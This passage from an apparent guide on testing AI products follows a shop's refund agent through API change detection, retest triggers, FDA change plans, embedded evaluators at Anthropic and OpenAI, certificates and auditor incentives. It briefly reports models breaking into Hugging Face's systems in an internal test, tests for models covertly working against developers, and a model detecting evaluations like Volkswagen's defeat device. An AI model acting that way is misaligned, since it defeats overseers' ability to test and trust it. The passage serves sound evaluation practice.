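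*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its output alone. The tester first finds short prompts for which the model has two almost equally likely first words. When randomness in word choice is set as low as possible, most prompts always get the same first word, but these sometimes get one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. To check for a change, the tester only has to send the prompts again and see whether both words still appear.

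They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Checking every hour would cost about 52 cents a year per service. The services were inexpensive, so the leading laboratories' main models may change at a different rate. A separate search of 131 services found no suitable prompt for about a fifth of them.

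Suppliers that secretly use a cheaper model for only some requests are harder to catch. Honest suppliers also run the same model with different settings, such as the amount of randomness or the penalty for repetition, and an overly sensitive test would wrongly flag them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, runs its own copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely each response would be from that model. Different settings tend to shift this measure for all responses together, so the method adjusts for that shift and counts the responses that still look out of place.

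The method raised a false alarm at most 6.9 percent of the time on 26 services that appeared honest. It was also tested on simulated cheating, with responses from other models mixed in. When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method caught the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But it never caught the substitution in one setting, where the substitute was an older release of the same model.

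The researchers also tried an adapted version of an earlier method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). After they set its threshold to tolerate the honest suppliers' different settings, it detected none of the 10 percent substitutions they tried. They were comparing it with their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Either way, it seems that tests must allow for honest variation.

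*API-TAIL* requires a copy of the advertised model, which rules out models like Claude whose weights companies don't release. Comparing a service's answers with its own earlier answers doesn't require a copy, but it can miss small or occasional faults. Chauvin and colleagues collected about 15 one-word answers a day from each service, so on most days they would have received none from a faulty server that handled 0.8 percent of requests.

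None of these methods shows whether a change makes the refund agent better or worse, but an alarm would be a reason to retest. The shop could ask the seller to run one of them and report any alarms. It could also send the same 30 requests to a test copy of the agent every morning and check whether any decisions have changed.

### Deciding in advance when to retest

A revalidation trigger is a change, named in advance, after which a claim must be tested again. Without triggers, somebody has to decide each time whether a change matters, usually while the seller is waiting to release it. The shop might use these:

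| Trigger | Evidence in doubt | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| The seller changes the model, instructions, tools or permissions | All results for the agent | Reruns the old cases, then tests new ones if the change could affect decisions |
| A type of request doubles its share for two weeks | Overall accuracy | Reweights, then tests more requests of that type |
| The return policy or consumer law changes | The answer key | Works out the right answers again and reruns the affected cases |
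| The weekly audit falls below the limit | The claim itself | Audits more decisions and looks for the cause |
| The seller sees the test cases | Comparisons between versions | Replaces the cases |
| Three months pass | Anything nobody has noticed changing | Tests a new sample |

The shop can check its limits against last year's records. If a limit would have set off a retest every second week, staff will soon ignore it.

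A trigger doesn't always require a full retest. Palia and colleagues suggest listing which parts of the product have changed and which have stayed the same, then asking how the change could affect the claim. The shop can explain why the old evidence still applies, retest the parts that changed, restrict the claim to the old configuration, or accept that it has no evidence for the new one. The explanation is easy if the seller only changes the colour of the chat window, but if the seller lets the agent read delivery photographs, the shop has to retest at least the disputed deliveries.

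The size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect. The instruction that made Claude Code worse was two sentences long. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the product's system prompt. It also removes individual lines to see what each one does. If a change might make the product less capable, Anthropic adds a waiting period and releases the change gradually.

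### Keeping old cases and adding new ones

If the shop uses the same 400 requests for years, it can compare every version of the agent, but the requests will look less and less like what customers send. Drawing a new sample for each test keeps the results relevant, but the shop can't easily tell whether a lower score comes from a worse agent or harder requests.

The shop can avoid most of this problem by keeping two test sets. The first is a fixed core of perhaps 150 requests, which it uses to compare versions. The core includes past failures, so it also serves as a regression test, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. The second set is a fresh random sample of requests from the past few months, which the shop uses to estimate how well the agent does now. It shouldn't average the two results, because a core full of past failures is harder than ordinary work.

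When the return policy changes, some answers in the core will be wrong. The shop should correct them and rerun the old version, because scores based on different answers aren't comparable. It should also rerun the old version when it replaces part of the core. Running both versions on both the old and the new cases shows how much of the change in the score comes from the cases.

A test is saturated when products score so well on it that their results no longer show which is better. If the last three versions of the agent got all 150 core requests right, the shop can't use the core to choose between them. It can add harder cases, or set a stricter standard by running each request several times and counting only those the agent always gets right. The shop should stop reporting the perfect score as evidence of progress, but keep the cases whose failure would be expensive, because they can still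 reveal that a new version has broken something. It can replace the rest with cases based on mistakes found in live use.

### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced the same problem with medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If every retraining required a review, manufacturers would have a reason not to fix known faults. The FDA therefore lets them submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another review.

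The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says a plan should have three parts, which the August 2025 version keeps. The first describes the planned changes, which should be few and specific. The second describes how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, including the pass criteria. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

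In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when a hospital patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer can release the new version if it gives significantly fewer false alarms and detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original, within a margin fixed beforehand. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new review before advertising this, because its plan includes no way to test predictions.

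In another example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings makes a change that is in the plan but has to use a different standard for correct answers. This also requires a new review, because a result based on a different standard doesn't meet the criteria that the FDA authorized.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version to prevent a slow decline. If each version were compared only with the previous one and could score up to one point lower, performance could fall ten points over ten updates without any update failing. When a change fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

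Under the guidance, manufacturers should also explain how newer test data will supplement or replace old data, so that the results reflect current patients and care. If they reuse test data, they should explain how they will keep their developers from learning too much about it.

The shop could write a small version of this into its contract. The seller may edit the agent's instructions if, on cases that the shop holds, the new version scores no more than two points below either the December configuration or the latest one. The seller would need the shop's agreement and a new test to give the agent a new permission or let it answer in Spanish.

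The FDA's approach fits the refund agent less well for three reasons. A manufacturer normally controls its device, while the seller of the agent can't plan for changes the laboratory makes without telling it. The effects of a change are also easier to list for software with one narrow task than for an agent that holds conversations and moves money. Finally, the FDA can take legal action against a manufacturer that departs from its plan, while the shop can only enforce its contract.

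### Full retests and frequent updates

A full retest before every update would be the safest rule if updates were rare. But if the seller updated the agent every week, the shop would always be testing, and customers would wait longer for improvements. A delay can also do harm, for instance if the update stops a fraud that is already costing money.

The cost of testing depends mostly on staff time. Rerunning the core takes little of it, because a program compares the decisions with answers that staff have already worked out, and someone only has to read the cases that changed. A fresh sample takes more, because staff have to work out new answers. It therefore makes sense to run the core for every update, however small, and to test a fresh sample every quarter or when a trigger occurs. The seller can also combine several small updates into a monthly release, though this makes it harder to tell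 which update caused a new failure.

Frequent testing gives a bad update more chances to pass by luck. If the seller submits slightly different versions until one passes, the shop may end up with the luckiest version rather than the best one. The shop should record every attempt, as the FDA requires for failed changes, and test the version that passes on requests that weren't used in any earlier attempt.

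For an urgent fix, the shop can install the new version at once but have staff approve its payments until the tests are finished. If the update performs worse, the shop can return to the old configuration, provided the seller has kept a copy and the laboratory still offers the model it used.

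## Deciding who should test and how far to trust the result

The shop has tested the refund agent, audited it every week and rerun its test cases for each update. That is a lot of work for a retailer, and most buyers of AI products will rely at least partly on someone else's tests. They then need assurance, which is evidence and judgement, often from an outside party, about a product they must rely on but can't check themselves.

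### Five kinds of tester

The table compares the people who might test the refund agent.

| Tester | Access | Expertise | Incentives | Freedom to publish | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller | Its own instructions, tools and logs | Knows the product best | Wants to sell, but also to avoid expensive failures | Complete, so it can publish only the good results | What is peculiar to one shop's customers |
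| The shop | The product, the orders and the payment ledger | Knows refunds, but often little about testing | Loses money on errors, but may want to justify the purchase | Depends on the contract | Rare failures, and causes inside the product |
| A paid outside assessor | Whatever the client agrees to show | Usually strong in testing, weaker in the shop's trade | Wants to be hired again | Depends on the contract | Anything outside the agreed scope |
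| A regulator | Documents it can demand by law | Varies | Protects the public, with limited staff | Wide, apart from confidential material | Problems that nobody has complained about |
| An uninvited outsider | What any customer can see | Varies from excellent to poor | Gets more attention for a failure than for a pass | Nearly complete | Causes, and products it can't get hold of |

Vadlamani and colleagues sort testers by how much of a system they can examine. A company's own staff usually have white-box access, meaning they can examine the system's internal workings. Outside researchers and users have black-box access, so they can only send inputs and look at outputs. Most paid assessors and regulators have access somewhere in between. The refund agent's seller has mixed access because it rents its model. It can read its own instructions and code but knows little more about the model than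 the shop does.

The tester with the most access doesn't always find the fault first. Anthropic could read Claude Code's source, but it needed customer complaints to trace the three changes that had damaged the product. The shop's staff will notice at once if the agent applies the Christmas return policy to an order from March, even though they can't see any code.

Sellers have the least influence over outsiders who test without an invitation, but can also shut them out most easily. Thomson Reuters refused researchers access to its Westlaw tool three times before they could test it. A regulator can demand records that no researcher would get, but it often acts after customers have paid for the product, as the FTC did with Workado.

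It makes sense to divide the testing. The seller can run broad, repetitive tests cheaply and fix what it finds, while the shop tests the agent on its own requests. An outside specialist is most useful for fraud, where the shop lacks the skill and the seller may not want to look hard. Many who advised NTIA thought the need for independent evaluation should depend on the risk, so a bank buying a loan assessor should spend far more on outsiders than a shop that refunds shoes.

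### METR's staff at Anthropic

Outside evaluators of the most advanced models used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally and depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during an internal test, so a check just before release could not have caught the problem. Apollo Research, a safety organization, has an interest in the argument because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face case still supports the argument.

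Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have desks and equipment at the company, and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish what it finds and Anthropic can't veto it, but Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed beforehand, and it decides whether information belongs in one of them.

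These terms are better than the earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block their review entirely. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they kept all their conclusions. But the public might never have heard of a blocked review, so a published one was weaker evidence than it seemed.

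On November 5, METR published its first results from the deeper access in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

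Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined in a letter dated December 4 to supply the omitted material, which the company considers commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

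Everyone outside the company, including Parliament, therefore has to decide how far to trust METR's judgement. One reason to trust it is that METR has publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

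### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. They work under narrower terms.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement between the two organizations. For six weeks from early December, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception and similar faults in its models. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. It can also ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

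Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence that documents are least likely to contain, such as an engineer's doubts about a safeguard. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

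In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In the same article, OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff whom the company hasn't approved in advance. Von Arx is right about the gap, at least for Transluce, which says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that the programme falls short of the promise but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to let in four credible groups.

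### The Accord's auditors and NIST's hidden tests

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. According to Anthropic, which signed it, signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz says OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of keeping its commitments under the Accord. No standards exist yet for embedded assessments, so two companies could keep this pledge in very different ways.

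Developers have less control over NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which grades models on data hidden from developers. PYMNTS reports that the first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety video. Developers choose whether to submit a model, and a published result is not a government endorsement. NIST warns that scores on so few tasks may not predict performance elsewhere.

AITE also accepts test data from outside experts and runs leading models on it. Once the programme covers ordinary text, a group of retailers could give it several thousand old refund requests with agreed answers. The retailers would then not have to trust a seller's figures for the underlying model, but each would still have to test the agent built on that model.

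| Arrangement | What the testers examine | Kind of object |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risk assessments and the speed of its research | Models and company practices |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Models and company controls |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Models |
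| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest training run of one type, and the monitoring of models | Models and company controls |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The company's own tests for deception and similar faults | Company controls; public results on released models only |
| Auditors or evaluators under the Accord | Whatever each company arranges with them | Models, company controls or both |
| NIST's AITE | Answers to hidden test questions | Models |

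None of these arrangements tests a finished product like the refund agent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did not either. It assessed risks from agents that four AI companies used internally. If the agent's seller advertises that its model comes from a laboratory with embedded evaluators, the shop learns something about how that laboratory manages severe risks, but nothing about how the agent handles disputed deliveries. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, made the related point that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one if the software around it is better, EconoTimes reports. Singapore's assurance pilot, which paired companies with specialist testers of whole applications, is a closer precedent for what the shop needs.

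### What a certificate or label can attest

A certificate can show that a company follows a certain process. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a standard for how an organization manages its AI systems, and a certifier checks whether the organization has the required policies, responsibilities and reviews. A seller with this certificate probably keeps better records than one without it. But certification doesn't measure how often the seller's agent refunds the wrong amount, so the product can still be mediocre even if the company is careful.

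Another kind of certificate records that one version passed a stated test on a certain date. This is closer to what the shop wants, if it is buying that version. If a refund agent was tested on December 15, its certificate becomes doubtful as soon as the seller replaces the model, even though the badge on the seller's website looks the same.

The most ambitious kind of certificate covers continuing performance. To issue one, the certifier needs live data or repeated samples, notice of every change, and the power to withdraw the certificate. Such a certificate deserves suspicion if it doesn't give the date of the last inspection. Passing the official test is not enough either. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the laboratory emissions test and reduced emissions only while it ran. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the resulting scandal as an example of a manipulated test.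 An AI model that detects an evaluation could cause the same problem without anybody intending it.

A label also can't provide more evidence than the test behind it. Kaur argues mathematically that once a test has produced its result, no rescoring, relabelling or reformatting can increase the information it gives about safety. A gold seal based on 400 clean cases can't show that wrongful payments are rarer than 1 in 10,000 if the cases themselves can't.

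AI certifiers could borrow the format of financial auditors' reports. In a comment to NTIA, an accounting organization said that an independent accountant's report states the criteria, the level of assurance, the limitations, and the separate responsibilities of the auditor and the company's management. A buyer who read "limited assurance, based on documents supplied by the seller" would know not to treat the certificate as evidence that the product had been tested.

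### When the seller chooses and pays the assessor

An assessor hired by the seller has a reason to be lenient, because a seller who dislikes the report can hire somebody else next year. The seller can also distort the result without anyone lying, by defining the scope to exclude disputed deliveries or by commissioning three assessments and publishing only one.

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee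 from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Smokestack emissions are also easier to remeasure than an agent's judgement. But AI certifiers face such a similar problem that they would need a good reason to expect their clients to influence them less.

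AI evaluators have so far dealt with the conflict mainly by refusing payment. METR is funded by donations and says it discloses any conflict of interest it can't remove. According to Bot Mutiny, it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot either. Both still depend on the companies for access and computing, and an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report may worry that it won't be invited back.

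Commercial ties can be closer. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, since the main readers of its work are OpenAI's own researchers, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't be financially dependent on the company it evaluates. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but having that much invested in the partnership gives it a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

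Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support it. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These are useful, but disclosure doesn't remove evaluators' incentive to please the companies that pay them. A pool of money that the companies can't direct would weaken that incentive much more.

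The shop can choose the assessor itself without waiting for a national scheme. It could agree to pay the fee whatever the result, perhaps sharing the cost with other shops that use the same agent. If the seller insists on paying, the shop can still ask the assessor directly for the full report and have someone else rerun twenty of the cases.

### Whether people rely on published results appropriately

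Even an honest, accurate test result is useful only if people act on it sensibly. People rely on a product appropriately when they accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones, so trusting a product more is an improvement only if the product is reliable enough to justify it.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large randomized experiments in which ordinary people predicted the outcomes of speed dates. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's and could then change their own. The researchers gave different groups different accuracy figures for the model. People's willingness to follow the model depended on both the stated accuracy and how well they saw it perform, and the effect of the stated figure could change with the observed one. An advertised accuracy of 95 percent will therefore probably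 influence the shop's staff most in January, before they have seen many of the agent's decisions.

An overall accuracy figure can help people choose between products, as it did in Erlei and colleagues' experimental market, but it doesn't help with an individual decision. An employee who knows that the agent is right 93 percent of the time still can't tell whether it is right about a particular refund.

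General warnings don't seem to solve this. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 people to answer logic questions or estimate numbers from images. Participants answered alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, some saw the uncertain parts highlighted, and others got advice that left the answer implicit. These measures made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance overall, because more suspicious people can reject good advice too.

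Information about the particular answer looks more promising. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's judgements became more accurate. This works only if the model tends to be more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones, which the refund agent's seller would have to show.

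Labels have a similar weakness. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, and found that a certification label increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The study didn't test whether labels helped people make better decisions. If a label raises trust equally in good and bad agents, it makes the bad ones more dangerous.

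These experiments give the shop another reason to turn test results into rules, as it did for disputed deliveries. A "93% accurate" notice above the chat desk might even make staff check less carefully.

### A checklist for reading a test report

If the answers to these questions aren't in the report on the refund agent, the shop should ask the seller and, if there is one, the assessor.

1. Which configuration did the testers use, and is it the one on sale now?
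2. What exactly was the claim, and did someone fix the pass mark before seeing the results?
3. Where did the test cases come from, and had the seller seen them?
4. Did the testers check what happened, such as payments in the ledger, or only what the product said?
5. How many cases did they run, how many failed, and what range of true rates fits that result? If nothing failed, how common could the failure still be?
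6. How did the product do on the kinds of case that cost us most, and did it give the same answer when asked again?
7. Who chose the assessor, who paid, and could the seller have stopped or cut the report?
8. What did the assessor ask to see and not get?
9. What did nobody test, and which changes would make the report out of date?
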